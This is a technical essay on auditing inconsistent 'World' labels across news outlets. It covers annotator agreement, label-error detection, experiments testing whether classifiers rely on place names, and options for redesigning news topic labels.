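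An audit can have people assign labels from the text alone. They cannot apply an outlet's rule unless the text reveals it, so their labels show how much of the rule a reader can recover. *FrenchNews-7* collected such labels for 270 articles from its unseen outlets, and YNAT collected them for a whole dataset.

Park, Han and colleagues (2021) built YNAT, part of the Korean benchmark set *KLUE*, from 70,000 headlines that the Yonhap News Agency published between 2016 and 2020. The articles came from seven sections: politics, economy, society, culture, world, IT/science and sports. A headline may not reflect the main subject of its article, so thirteen workers from a Korean crowdsourcing platform, who had passed a trial round, labeled the headlines without seeing the sections. Each headline went to three workers, who independently chose up to three topics in order of relevance.

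Park and colleagues first removed 2,953 headlines that workers had reported as toxic, too uninformative to classify, or likely to contain personal information. All three workers made the same first choice for 60.5% of the remaining 67,047 headlines. Two agreed on another 34.8%, and all three differed on 4.7%. (The paper prints the number of unanimous headlines as 40,359, but only 40,539 fits its totals.) They then discarded the headlines without a majority, which left 63,892.

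They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.713 for this final set. Alpha compares the observed disagreement between annotators, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the final set, 23,353 headlines had one dissenter, so two of the three pairs of workers disagreed on each of them. In total, about 24% of all pairs disagreed. Chance would produce about 85% disagreement, given how common each topic was, and 1 − 0.24/0.85 is roughly the published figure. Including the discarded headlines would lower alpha to about 0.67.

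Park and colleagues gave the workers key terms for each topic, taken from the subsections of the news site Naver. The terms for World were only regions: "Asia/Australia", "America", "Europe" and "Middle East/Africa". The terms for Politics included parliament, diplomacy and North Korea.

The World list doesn't name a home country, so "Asia", taken literally, would include a vote in Seoul. The workers presumably treated South Korea as home without being told, as Yonhap's editors would. The World class barely changed in size, from 10,000 headlines before relabeling to 9,931 after, while IT/science fell from 11,000 to 6,376. These are net changes, so headlines may have moved both into and out of World.

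Annotators in Japan could follow the same list just as consistently and put the vote in Seoul under World. Suppose three Korean and three Japanese annotators label 100 political stories, half about each country. Each group puts its own country's stories under Politics and the other country's under World. Alpha is 1 within each group, but about −0.2 for all six annotators together, which is worse than chance. An auditor who hired only one group would report perfect agreement and miss that the other group uses the label differently.

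A majority vote would not fix this. With two Korean annotators and one Japanese annotator per story, the Korean answer would win every time.

*Counting on Consensus* (2026) similarly warns that like-minded experts can agree closely while reinforcing a shared bias. It recommends recording annotators' backgrounds alongside agreement scores. In *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025), a Portuguese and a Brazilian annotator labeled the same news articles. Although they shared a language, the one from Portugal sometimes had to look up acronyms such as STF, Brazil's supreme court, and the Brazilian often better understood a story's causes and likely consequences.

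Raters from different countries can also agree less than raters from one place. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) analysed emotion labels from raters in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest, and from an international group, which had the lowest agreement. The result shows how the choice of raters can affect a reliability score, but it does not show that nationality caused the disagreement, and it may not carry over from emotions to news sections.

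An audit of "World" should therefore recruit annotators from at least two of the outlets' home countries and measure agreement within and between the groups. It should also keep the labels annotators gave before any discussion, because discussion may remove the disagreement the audit is meant to find.

### Step 5: Train on one source and test on another

The auditor now trains a small classifier on each outlet and tests it on the others. A confusion table counts how often the classifier predicted each label for stories with a given recorded label. In the two-outlet example, a classifier that learned the American outlet's rule would produce this table on the Indian outlet's 200 stories:

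| Recorded label | Predicted Politics | Predicted World |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0 | 140 |
| World | 60 | 0 |

Every answer is wrong, with the two labels swapped. A real classifier would produce a less tidy table, but errors caused by the outlets' different home countries should still mostly be confusions between World and the domestic labels. These errors should also be much more common in stories about the two home countries than in stories about a third country, such as Brazil, that both outlets treat as foreign.

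Any new outlet brings unfamiliar topics and writing styles, so the auditor needs to compare outlets with the same home country. If a classifier trained on one American newspaper does well on another American newspaper but confuses World with Politics on an Indian one, the difference in home country is a more likely explanation than unfamiliar topics or style. A classifier that passes this check of the labels may still rely on place names, so the auditor needs to test for that separately.

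The auditor should read the whole table because an overall score can conceal a problem with a single category, as it did with the tobacco documents. Larson and Leach trained the LayoutLMv3 model on the original labels and tested it on newer documents from other sources, where its accuracy was 83.7%. Training on corrected labels raised this to 97.2%, and almost all of the gain came from handwritten pages. Models trained on the original labels recognised 16% to 31% of those pages, compared with 93% for models trained on the corrected labels.

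### An audit of 400,000 labels

Larson and Leach's audit is a useful model because they defined the labels before counting errors. The dataset lacked criteria for its categories, so they read 1,000 documents from each one and wrote their own.

Seven undergraduate volunteers then spent about two years checking every label. They worked through batches of 1,000 documents from one category and marked each document as meeting the criteria, not meeting them, or uncertain. The project lead reviewed every negative or uncertain answer and a sample of the positive ones, and the team revised the criteria when new borderline cases came up. On a sample of 1,500 documents, agreement was 0.74 by Fleiss's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance.

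About 10.5% of the labels were wrong: 5.2% of the documents fit none of the categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fit more than one. The best published model has an error rate of 1.2%, so it must reproduce most of the wrong labels in the test set.

Almost a third of the "letter" labels were wrong, compared with 1.5% of the "résumé" labels. When the team corrected the labels, 84% of the relabeled letters became memos and 87% of the relabeled invoices became budgets. Errors that run so strongly in one direction probably occur because nobody defined the boundary between the two categories.

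An earlier review of 16,000 training documents estimated the error rate at 8.1%, excluding documents with several valid labels. The full review found 9.0% on the same basis, so the sample gave a reasonable estimate of the overall rate. But some patterns became visible only in the full review. For example, press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation", but more often under "presentation".

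The audit also links wrong labels to shortcuts, because the image models used the identification codes mainly on pages whose content did not support their label. Erasing the codes lowered the models' accuracy by 12 to 18 points on test pages that fit no category, fit several or remained uncertain, but by only 2 to 4 points on the rest. News classifiers might likewise rely on source cues most for stories that outlets label differently, although nobody has tested this.

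Larson and Leach judged all the documents by a single set of criteria, which suits a single archive but not news from several outlets. If an auditor judged an Indian newspaper by an American newspaper's definition of World, the audit would report many labels as mistakes even though they were correct by the Indian newspaper's own definition. The auditor should first check whether each label follows its own outlet's rule, and record separately whether it follows the common rule that the developer wants.

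### Why tools that look for label errors can miss the difference

Checking labels by hand is slow, so developers often use software to find suspicious ones. Confident learning, a common method, trains a model on the existing labels and flags examples where its predictions conflict with the recorded label. This works when errors are rare and scattered, because the model learns mostly from correct labels.

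Larson and Leach tried confident learning on the tobacco test pages, where their own review had found 11.8% of the labels wrong or uncertain. Depending on the model, the method estimated an error rate between 2.0% and 6.0% and found only 10.5% to 22.8% of these labels. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model, found the fewest because it had learned the labeling mistakes. On pages whose labels the team had corrected, it predicted the old label 76% of the time and the corrected one 16% of the time.

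When the news comes from several countries, the audit's result depends on what the model has learned. Suppose an auditor flags every story in the unequal pool whose label differs from the model's prediction. If the model uses only the place, the audit flags all 200 of the Indian outlet's stories and none of the American outlet's. If the model can also identify the outlet, it predicts every label correctly and the audit flags nothing. The first result would suggest that the Indian outlet labels carelessly, and the second that the dataset has no problems, but both outlets follow their own rules exactly. Changing the flagged labels to match the predictions would apply the American outlet's geography to the whole pool, so stories about Indian elections would be labelled World whichever outlet published them.

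The usual description of label errors also leaves out the source. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes among errors that occur completely at random, depend only on the label, or depend on both the text and the label.

Label errors that depend on the text are harder to find because a model can learn them. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that when the wrong labels came from people, a model's measured performance could rise while its true performance fell. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) points out that a separate test set may not reveal the problem if its labels came from the same process.

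A search aimed at a suspected pattern can do better. CoNLL, a dataset for finding names in text, often labels sports teams as places when they should be organisations. In *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (2022), researchers chose ten documents about soccer and looked for the training examples that most influenced a model's predictions on them. This method was much better than simpler error scores at finding the mislabelled teams, but slightly worse at finding random errors. An auditor of news labels could start with a few Indian election stories and check whether the most influential training examples come from outlets that treat India as foreign.

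## How can one test whether a trained model relies on place names?

An audit may show that most training stories containing "India" are labelled World. A classifier trained on that data could still classify the same stories without using that word, relying instead on "rupees", the names of politicians or an outlet's style. Counting words and labels can't show which of these clues the classifier uses, so the developer has to run experiments on it.

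Testing whether a model relies on place names requires a list of the words that count as place names. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026) instructs a language model to extract "Germany" and the "Paris" in "Paris pub", but to leave out "a Jamaican", "in Spanish" and "US Supreme Court". This narrow definition suits locating disasters, since a Jamaican may be outside Jamaica. A shortcut test needs a broader list, because "US Supreme Court" identifies a country as clearly as "United States" does.

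### Training on place names alone

As a quick first test, the developer can train a second classifier on only a list of each story's place names, with the original labels, and compare its score with that of always giving the most common label. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) prepares similar inputs by listing a text's names in order of first appearance, as in "Paul; Macedonia". For this test, the developer would keep only the place name, "Macedonia".

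In the unequal pool of American and Indian stories, a classifier given only the place names would score 80%, compared with 70% for always answering Politics. The place names therefore predict the label. But the original classifier may not rely on them, because it can also use the many other words in the stories.

A poor score from a places-only classifier can also mislead, because it does not rule out reliance on place names. In the equal pool, such a classifier can do no better than always answering Politics, but a classifier that also recognises the outlet needs the place to label every story. Training a separate places-only classifier on each outlet would reveal this, since both would score 100%.

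Place names also carry information about a story's subject. "Wimbledon" suggests tennis and "Gaza" suggests war, so a high score doesn't prove that the classifier learned which countries are foreign.

How useful names are to a classifier depends on the task. In *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on only the names, hashtags and numbers in disaster tweets. Its internal representations worked well for identifying the disaster but poorly for sorting tweets by what they reported, such as damage or requests for help. A similar network would probably do better on the "World" category, which depends more directly on place.

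### Scoring the words behind a prediction

Attribution methods examine the original classifier by giving each word in a text a score for its influence on the prediction. One common method, SHAP, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It averages the effect of adding a word over every order in which the words could be added:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

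N is the set of all n words, S is a subset without word i, and v(S) is the model's probability for a label when the text contains only the words in S. Suppose a classifier gives the label World a probability of 25% with neither "election" nor "Hungary", 35% with "election" alone, 55% with "Hungary" alone and 85% with both. "Hungary" raises the probability by 30 points if it is added before "election" and by 50 if it is added after, so its score is the average, 40. The score for "election" is 20, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 60 points.

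In *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP to a classifier that labelled social media posts about Covid-19 as true or false. "Rwanda", "Tanzania" and "Nicaragua" were among the most influential words. A country's name is weak evidence of whether a claim is true, so their influence was a reason to suspect that the classifier relied on a shortcut.

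For "World", a high score for "Hungary" in an election story may be what an editor would want. The scores are more useful for a story about something like Tesco's sales in Hungary, where the place should not matter. Someone still has to interpret them, as with the attribution check in *FrenchNews-7*.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tested attribution on shortcuts they had planted. They trained sound classifiers on recordings in which a target sound always occurred with another sound, such as applause with laughter or flowing liquid with a woman's voice. Testing the classifiers with and without the second sound showed whether they relied on it. For liquid, average recall over target and other sounds fell from 0.847 to 0.579 without the voice.

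Recall fell significantly for four of the five pairs. It did not for barking dogs with ticking clocks, so that pair served as a negative control. Bolaños and colleagues then used attribution to identify the most influential moments and language models to describe them. This exposed three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, birdsong with wind, it produced only the vague description "continuous sound".

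Attribution can suggest which cue a classifier relies on, but the evidence that the sound classifiers relied on the cue came from comparing results with and without it. That comparison used different recordings of the target sound, so the cue may not have been the only difference. With text, a developer can keep the same story and change only the place name.

### Masking the places

The simplest test is to hide every place name. If a classifier labels the Tesco story World when "Hungary" is visible but Business when it is hidden, the name contributed to the error.

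Replacing every place name with a single marker, such as "PLACE", would turn a meeting between France and Germany into a meeting between PLACE and PLACE, which hides that they are two different places. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) avoids the same problem with people's names by giving each person a numbered marker that stays the same throughout a text. But a classifier trained without numbered markers may change its answer only because they are unfamiliar.

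The speech-encoder study replaces place names with ordinary phrases such as "the city" or "the region" and adjusts the grammar around them, so "Ancient China" becomes "that ancient land". This makes the text less odd, though "the region elected a new parliament" is still unusual news writing. Masking a similar number of company names would show how much of the effect comes from the odd wording rather than the missing place names.

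Masking also removes legitimate information. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) measured this by scoring how positive financial headlines were with and without their names, then using both scores to explain stock returns. The coefficient was 0.315 for the original headlines and 0.135 for the anonymised ones, so the names had helped convey what the news meant. A news classifier that finds fewer World stories after masking may likewise have lost evidence it was right to use.

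Researchers can also mask names during training, so that the model is familiar with the markers that replace them. Seeberger and colleagues trained BERT this way on three collections of disaster tweets, hiding each name, hashtag and number with a probability of 80%. They tested the models on later disasters that were not in the training data. The table gives macro-F1 in percent, averaged over five training runs.

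| Collection | Ordinary training | Training with masks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumAID | 68.59 | 69.08 | +0.49 |
| CrisisLex | 51.84 | 54.35 | +2.51 |
| TREC-IS | 50.43 | 52.65 | +2.22 |

These gains suggest that ordinary training made BERT rely somewhat on details of past disasters. The effect of place names alone is unclear, because mentions of people, hashtags and casualty figures were removed too.

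González Silot and colleagues reported larger changes when they replaced the names of people, places and organisations with the names of their categories. For a model trained on one collection of Covid-19 posts, macro-F1 on that collection fell only slightly, from 98.50 to 96.95. On CTF, another Covid-19 collection, the score rose from 31.49 to 54.00, but random guessing would score about 50 there. The researchers also deleted hashtags, web addresses, usernames and emoticons, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from replacing the names.

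### Swapping one place for another

Swapping in a real place name avoids strange markers. *What is in a name?* (2025) gives a procedure that replaces each country with a randomly chosen one, using the same replacement at every mention. The paper treats the rest of the meaning as unchanged, which is often wrong for news. Replacing "Hungary" with "Scotland" can leave a story about Scotland's parliament in Budapest, with prices in forints. The swap may also change the correct label, as it did for the election sentence.

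Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, provide a simple measure of the result. They took events from the "World" section of Google News, wrote claims about them, and replaced the names with fictional ones to see whether language models were checking claims from memory. Their "overturn rate" is the share of predictions that change:

$$\text{OTR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i \neq \hat{y}'_i\right]$$

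Here ŷ is the prediction for the original text, ŷ′ is the prediction after the swap, and the bracket equals 1 if they differ. The measure treats a change from Business to World the same as the reverse, so a test of place names should count the two separately. Fictional countries would also be a poor choice for this label because no publisher has a rule for them.

The measured effect of a place name can depend greatly on what it is compared with. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, asked 27 models that accept images and text whether a picture, usually from a satellite, showed disaster damage. They varied only whether a sentence named a place, and which place it named. On pictures of intact buildings, the models wrongly reported damage 7.4% of the time with no place named and 12.6% when the sentence named the place shown, which a disaster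 later struck. The rate was 2.5% when the sentence named a control place that had no well-known disaster.

An ordinary place name therefore also changed the answers, in the opposite direction from the disaster site's name. The effect of naming the disaster site is 5.2 points compared with no place name and 10.1 compared with the control place, so a text with no place name is not necessarily a neutral baseline. These models are not news classifiers, but a developer who only compared stories with and without "Hungary" could run into the same problem.

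### A small swap protocol

Suppose a British newspaper wants to test a classifier that sorts stories into its sections. The developer could proceed as follows:

1. Choose 200 Business stories set in Britain that would stay in Business wherever they happened, and 100 political stories that would move to World if they happened abroad. Two editors should confirm the correct section before and after each swap.
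2. Pair each British place with a foreign place of the same kind that is about as common in the training data. Leeds might be paired with Lyon, but not with a village that the classifier has never encountered.
3. Replace every mention, including adjectives such as "British", and discard stories that no longer make sense.
4. Record the predicted section and the probability of World before and after the swap.
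5. Repeat the test on the same stories with two control swaps, one British place for another and one company for another.

The controls show how often the classifier changes its answer merely because a name changed. An invented result for the Business stories might look like this:

| Swap | Predictions that change to World |
|---|---|
| British place to foreign place | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| British place to another British place | 4 of 200 (2%) |
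| Company to another company | 6 of 200 (3%) |

The foreign places would then account for a rise of 12 or 13 points beyond the controls. Each of those changes is an error, because the stories still belong in Business. For the 100 political stories, whose correct section does change, a high share of changes would be a good result.

The share of changed predictions can miss smaller effects. In the two-outlet pool with 60% of its stories from the American outlet, swapping India for the United States would change none of the best place-only rule's predictions, but it would change the probability of World by 17 percentage points. The developer should also report the average change in probability. For a pooled dataset, the developer should report results separately for each outlet, because the same swap can have opposite correct answers at different outlets.

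### UNMASK: from a pattern to a tested effect

The protocol tests a shortcut that the developer already suspects. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava presented in August 2026, also searches for candidate shortcuts. First, GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each pattern as an executable rule that is true or false for a given text, such as one that checks whether the second sentence contains "no", "not" or "never".

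Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the rules against the examples, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, GPT-4o proposed 625 rules. Removing faulty rules and near-duplicates left 172.

For each combination of rule and label, UNMASK makes a two-by-two table of counts and applies Fisher's exact test. The test gives the probability of a table at least as uneven as the observed one if the rule and the label were unrelated. With 172 rules and three labels there are 516 tests, so at a threshold of 5% about 26 would succeed by chance even if no rule predicted anything. UNMASK therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

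$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

It accepts the rules with the k smallest p-values. Setting α to 0.05 is meant to keep false discoveries to an average of 5% of the accepted rules. Each accepted rule then has to pass again on the 30% of examples that UNMASK held back, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both parts of the data. UNMASK ranks the remaining rules by strength of association, share of the label's examples matched, and precision, and keeps the top ten.

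Everything up to this point describes the data. To test a model, UNMASK first checks whether it gives the associated label too often to examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. GPT-4o then edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The rule itself confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B judges the label of the edited text without being told the intended answer. Each accepted edit gives a change in the model's probability for the associated label *y*:

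$$\Delta p = p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A paired t-test checks whether the average change is larger than chance variation among the pairs would explain. UNMASK counts a pattern as used if the probability falls by more than three points on average and the drop is significant at the 1% level.

The tool confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, in all three training runs. Reducing the number of words two sentences shared lowered the probability of "follows from" by 15 points, and removing negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8. The tool confirmed three patterns on BERT but not on RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data, so one can't tell even from a correct audit of a dataset which patterns every model trained on it will use.

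The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed on both models. It combined "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence with "never", "none" or "no" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava interpret this as evidence that a strong correlation need not become a shortcut. That is true in general, but this pattern is a weak example because only 27 edited pairs were available. The average fall was 7.4 points, close to the result for negation, which had 421 pairs.

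A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. However, when a text contained several patterns, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each one.

UNMASK found ten predictive patterns in each of two collections of film reviews, such as the presence of "superb" or "excellent". It had enough examples to test five patterns in one collection and eight in the other, and it confirmed none. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the model is supposed to detect. But the edited reviews had to remain positive or negative, so they presumably contained other words with the same sentiment. The result therefore shows that the model did not depend on those particular words, but it may still have relied on words of that kind.

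Ravuru and Srivastava also used the confirmed patterns to retrain the models. This raised BERT's accuracy from 52.41% to as much as 64.99% on HANS, a test set designed so that the word-overlap shortcut fails.

### The rule UNMASK would need for "World"

Nobody has run UNMASK's search on news topics. AG News appears in the paper only as a test of whether models trained on sentence pairs can classify other texts. For a British newspaper, a suitable rule might begin like this, with the list extended to all foreign countries:

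```python
bool(re.search(r"\b(India|Indian|Hungary|Hungarian|New Zealand)\b", text))
```

UNMASK might never test the place-name rule. It instructs GPT-4o to propose patterns that are irrelevant to the task, which could exclude place names from the start. If GPT-4o did propose the rule, the filter for "definitional" patterns could discard it, because that filter removes patterns found in more than 90% of a label's examples. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 World stories name a foreign country, so the rule would just survive.

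The developer can switch this filter off, but the edits would still have to keep the label World. GPT-4o might therefore replace "Hungary" with "a country on the Danube", and a classifier that relied entirely on foreign settings might barely change its answer, much as the sentiment models did. For data from several countries, the rule would also need the publisher's home country, but UNMASK's rules receive only the text.

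Business stories avoid the first of these difficulties, since removing the country need not change their label. The developer could compare how often the classifier labels Business stories World when they name a foreign country and when they don't. The study of AG News error clusters did not include this comparison. Suppose the classifier makes this error on 60 of 600 stories that name a foreign country and 6 of 600 that don't. The difference could still arise because foreign business stories involve governments more often. The developer could then remove the country name from those 60 stories and, as a control, separately remove a company name from the same stories. Comparing the results would show how many of the errors depend on the country name.

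## How can the labels be redesigned?

If a classifier learned to rely on place names because its sources use the label "World" differently, the developer has six main options for changing the labels: drop "World", rename or describe it, replace it with topics, record topic and place separately, allow several labels per story, or keep the section label and store the publisher's home country with it.

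The table applies each option to five invented stories. All the publishers have sections called Politics, Business and World, and the British newspaper filed the minister's visit under World. The topics come from Media Topics, the standard list of news subjects.

| Option | Election in Kerala (Indian newspaper) | The same report (American outlet) | Tesco's sales in Hungary (British newspaper) | Flood in Brazil (American outlet) | British minister's talks in Hungary (British newspaper) |
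|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original section | Politics | World | Business | World | World |
| Drop "World" | Politics | Removed | Business | Removed | Removed |
| Rename it "Foreign news" | Politics | Foreign news | Business | Foreign news | Foreign news |
| Use topics | Politics | Politics | Economy, business and finance | Disaster, accident and emergency incident | Politics |
| Record topic and place | Politics; India | Politics; India | Economy, business and finance; Hungary | Disaster, accident and emergency incident; Brazil | Politics; Hungary and Britain |
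| Allow several labels | Politics | Politics and World | Business and World | World | Politics and World |
| Store the home country | Politics; home is India | World; home is the United States | Business; home is Britain | World; home is the United States | World; home is Britain |

The first two stories have the same text, and only the two options that use topics give them the same label. Storing the home country leaves the labels different but adds the fact that explains the difference.

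### Dropping the label

Maheshwari and Raina chose to remove the category, which takes one line of code but also removes every story in it. In the two-outlet example, dropping "World" deletes 300 of the 1,000 stories in each pool. The contradiction disappears because the remaining 700 stories all cover the publisher's own country and are labeled Politics. But the classifier then gets no American reports on Indian politics and no Indian reports on American politics.

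Users may still send the classifier stories about events abroad, and it will have to assign them a category. An election abroad could reasonably go under Politics, but a flood in Brazil has no suitable category unless the developer adds one for stories that don't fit elsewhere.

A study of plant diseases shows what can happen to errors when a class disappears. Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, trained a model to draw boxes around the signs of six grape diseases in photographs. In the training data, the boxes for five of the diseases enclosed individual lesions, but most boxes for the sixth, mosaic virus, covered a large part of the picture, often a whole leaf. Wang then ran the model on 5,156 pictures of cassava, maize and tomato plants, so any grape disease it reported was a false positive.

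The model drew boxes for 9,176 false positives, 5,379 of them for mosaic virus. When Wang removed that class and retrained the model, the total fell by 23%, to 7,056, but false positives rose by 51% for botrytis, a grey mould (from 3,537 to 5,350), and by 469% for downy mildew (from 215 to 1,225). Keeping the class but shrinking its boxes to a quarter of their area worked better, cutting the total by 35%.

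Wang trained each of these versions only once, and removing the class also removed a tenth of the training images. The large boxes also did not fully explain the errors. When Wang gave black rot, another of the diseases, boxes as large as those for mosaic virus, the model drew no false boxes for it. Wang therefore concludes that box size affected the number of errors but did not determine which class received them.

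This is only an analogy for news. The grape model can leave a picture of maize unmarked, but most news classifiers must choose a category. Maize is also outside the grape model's task, while a foreign election fits well under Politics. And the inconsistency was between classes in a single dataset, not between publishers. We therefore can't use the 51% to predict how many foreign stories would end up in the wrong category. But it does suggest a quick check, which is to run the new classifier on the World stories that the developer removed and count how many go into each category.

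### Renaming or describing it

Renaming a category matters to people and to models that take the names as input, such as large language models, but it makes no difference to an ordinary classifier, which represents its categories only as numbers.

*NatCat* (2020) shows how much a category name can leave out. Its models take a text and a category name and score how well they match, so they can use categories that were not in their training data. For AG News, the paper used "international" instead of "world" but did not measure how the change affected accuracy. Its BERT model was 75.6% accurate, and a common error in a similar model was labeling international stories as business.

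Three annotators, all members of the research project, also had trouble when they sorted 60 AG News items using only the category names and their own judgment. Their average accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 92.4% for a classifier trained on AG News. *NatCat* attributes the gap to a difference between what people think the labels mean and how the dataset uses them, which a trained classifier can learn from the examples. The sample is small, and the paper doesn't report how many of the errors involved "World", but the explanation fits that category, which includes American election news.

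Examples can show a model what a dataset's labels mean without training it. *PIAST*, from December 2025, adds examples to a handwritten instruction. A language model writes the examples and their labels. The program then repeatedly finds the example that contributes least to accuracy on real training items and keeps, replaces or deletes it. On AG News, accuracy was 82.3% with the instruction alone, 85.9% with examples added, and 87.4% with examples from a longer search.

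Ten of the 14 examples in the published prompt are labeled World, and none is labeled Sports. Four of the ten are about upcoming elections and read like domestic politics. A language model given only the word "World" might not label such stories that way, but the examples show that AG News does. The paper doesn't test the election examples separately, so they may not be responsible for the gain.

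A written description could serve the same purpose more openly. For AG News, it might be "politics, conflict, disasters and other public affairs in any country", and for HuffPost, it would be "events outside the United States". Writing these takes a few minutes and removes no stories. But the two descriptions contradict each other, so no single description will fit a dataset that combines both sources. Renaming the combined category "Foreign news" would be worse than keeping the current name, because it would be false for the AG News stories about American politics.

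### Replacing it with topics

A developer who wants to know what stories are about can replace the sections with topics. *MasakhaNEWS* (Adelani, Masiak and colleagues, 2023) did this for news in 16 languages spoken in Africa, including English and French. Most of the articles came from the BBC and Voice of America, which also published the Yorùbá and Hausa headlines labelled Nigeria, Africa and World. The new dataset has none of those three labels.

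The researchers started with six categories from the BBC's English site, which they considered well defined: business, entertainment, health, politics, sports and technology. They added religion because many African news sites cover it often. Annotators could also mark an article "uncategorized" if it fit none of the seven.

Volunteers read each article's headline and first two sentences. They labeled the first 200 articles in each language from scratch. The researchers then trained a classifier on these and on articles that already had suitable categories, and the volunteers corrected its predictions for the rest. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, ranged from 0.55 for Somali to 0.89 for isiXhosa, excluding Luganda and Rundi, which had only one annotator each. Annotators may agree more when correcting a classifier's suggestions than when labeling from scratch.

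An election in Ghana and one in Nigeria can now both be labeled politics, whichever country the readers live in. But the seven topics don't cover all the news. A report on an earthquake might fit none of them, and the final dataset has no "uncategorized" class. For English, Adelani and colleagues collected only articles that the BBC had placed in one of the six categories, so stories filed only under World never entered the dataset. They also dropped a topic from any language in which it had fewer than 72 articles, which is why Amharic has four topics and Hausa has seven.

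The best fully trained models reached an average F1 of 92.6%. That is a good result for these topics, but a deployed classifier would also receive kinds of stories the dataset leaves out.

### The IPTC topics

Media Topics covers much more of the news. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), an association of news agencies, publishers and their suppliers, maintains the list. It has more than 1,000 topics on up to five levels. The 17 top-level topics are the same as in its predecessor, Subject Codes, according to IPTC's *Media Topics* page.

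*LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (Kuzman and Ljubešić, 2024) uses the 17 top-level topics to build a news classifier without manually labeled training data. A large language model, the teacher, labeled the articles, and a smaller model, the student, learned from those labels.

They first wrote a description of each topic, combining IPTC's official definition with examples from the lower levels. The description of politics covers the "local, regional, national and international exercise of power", including elections, government policies and non-violent relations between countries. Whether a political story is domestic or foreign therefore no longer affects its label. Wars, terrorism and peace talks belong to a separate topic, "conflict, war and peace".

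These descriptions would also split the mixed World category, which covers war, elections, disasters and crime. Each new category would have its own topic and a more consistent vocabulary, so a list of foreign countries would no longer be the best single clue to a story's label.

The articles came from large collections of web pages in Slovenian, Croatian, Greek and Catalan. An existing classifier picked out the news, and Kuzman and Ljubešić kept at most the first 512 words of each article. They gave GPT-4o the descriptions and instructed it to choose one topic for every text, even when the topic was unclear. It labeled 21,000 articles for training and development and another 8,000 from which to choose a test set. The labeling took about six hours and cost about €230, or less than one cent per article.

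Relabeling all 31,900 World items in AG News at the same price per text would cost about €250, and probably less because they are much shorter. Renaming the category would not be enough, since World stories belong to many topics and no top-level topic is equivalent to the category, as *FrenchNews-7* found for "International".

For the test set, Kuzman and Ljubešić selected up to 18 articles per topic in each language, using GPT-4o's labels to balance the selection. One person then labeled them by hand and excluded 70 of the 1,199, mostly because they had no clear topic or contained several texts. GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 0.731 on the remaining 1,129, with its highest score on Slovenian (0.748) and its lowest on Catalan (0.702).

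That score looks better when compared with how well people agree. A second person labeled 339 of the articles, and the first person and GPT-4o labeled them again. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each comparison.

| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| First person and second person | 0.728 |
| First person and GPT-4o | 0.693 |
| Second person and GPT-4o | 0.752 |
| First person, first and second time | 0.796 |
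| GPT-4o, first and second time | 0.934 |

GPT-4o agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other. Its labels were more consistent over time than the first person's, although a model can be consistently wrong. The human labels are therefore an imperfect standard, and some of GPT-4o's apparent errors are probably defensible.

The student was XLM-RoBERTa, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages. After training on 15,000 of GPT-4o's labels, the best version had a macro-F1 of 0.746. The average over several training runs was within one point of GPT-4o's score, so the best result doesn't show that the student surpassed its teacher. A student trained on 1,000 articles was about four points worse than GPT-4o. The student is much cheaper to run, which matters to companies that sort millions of articles a day.

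Kuzman and Ljubešić also trained students on 5,000 articles in a single language and tested them on the others. The Croatian student had a macro-F1 of 0.733 on Slovenian articles, almost the same as the Slovenian student's 0.736, and it beat the Greek student on Greek articles by 0.739 to 0.706. Changing the language presumably also changed the home country of most of the publishers, so it is encouraging that the scores held up. But these scores are averages over all 17 topics. Kuzman and Ljubešić did not report separate results for foreign politics or test the effect of swapping place names, so the students could still be using "Gaza" as a shortcut to "conflict, war and peace".

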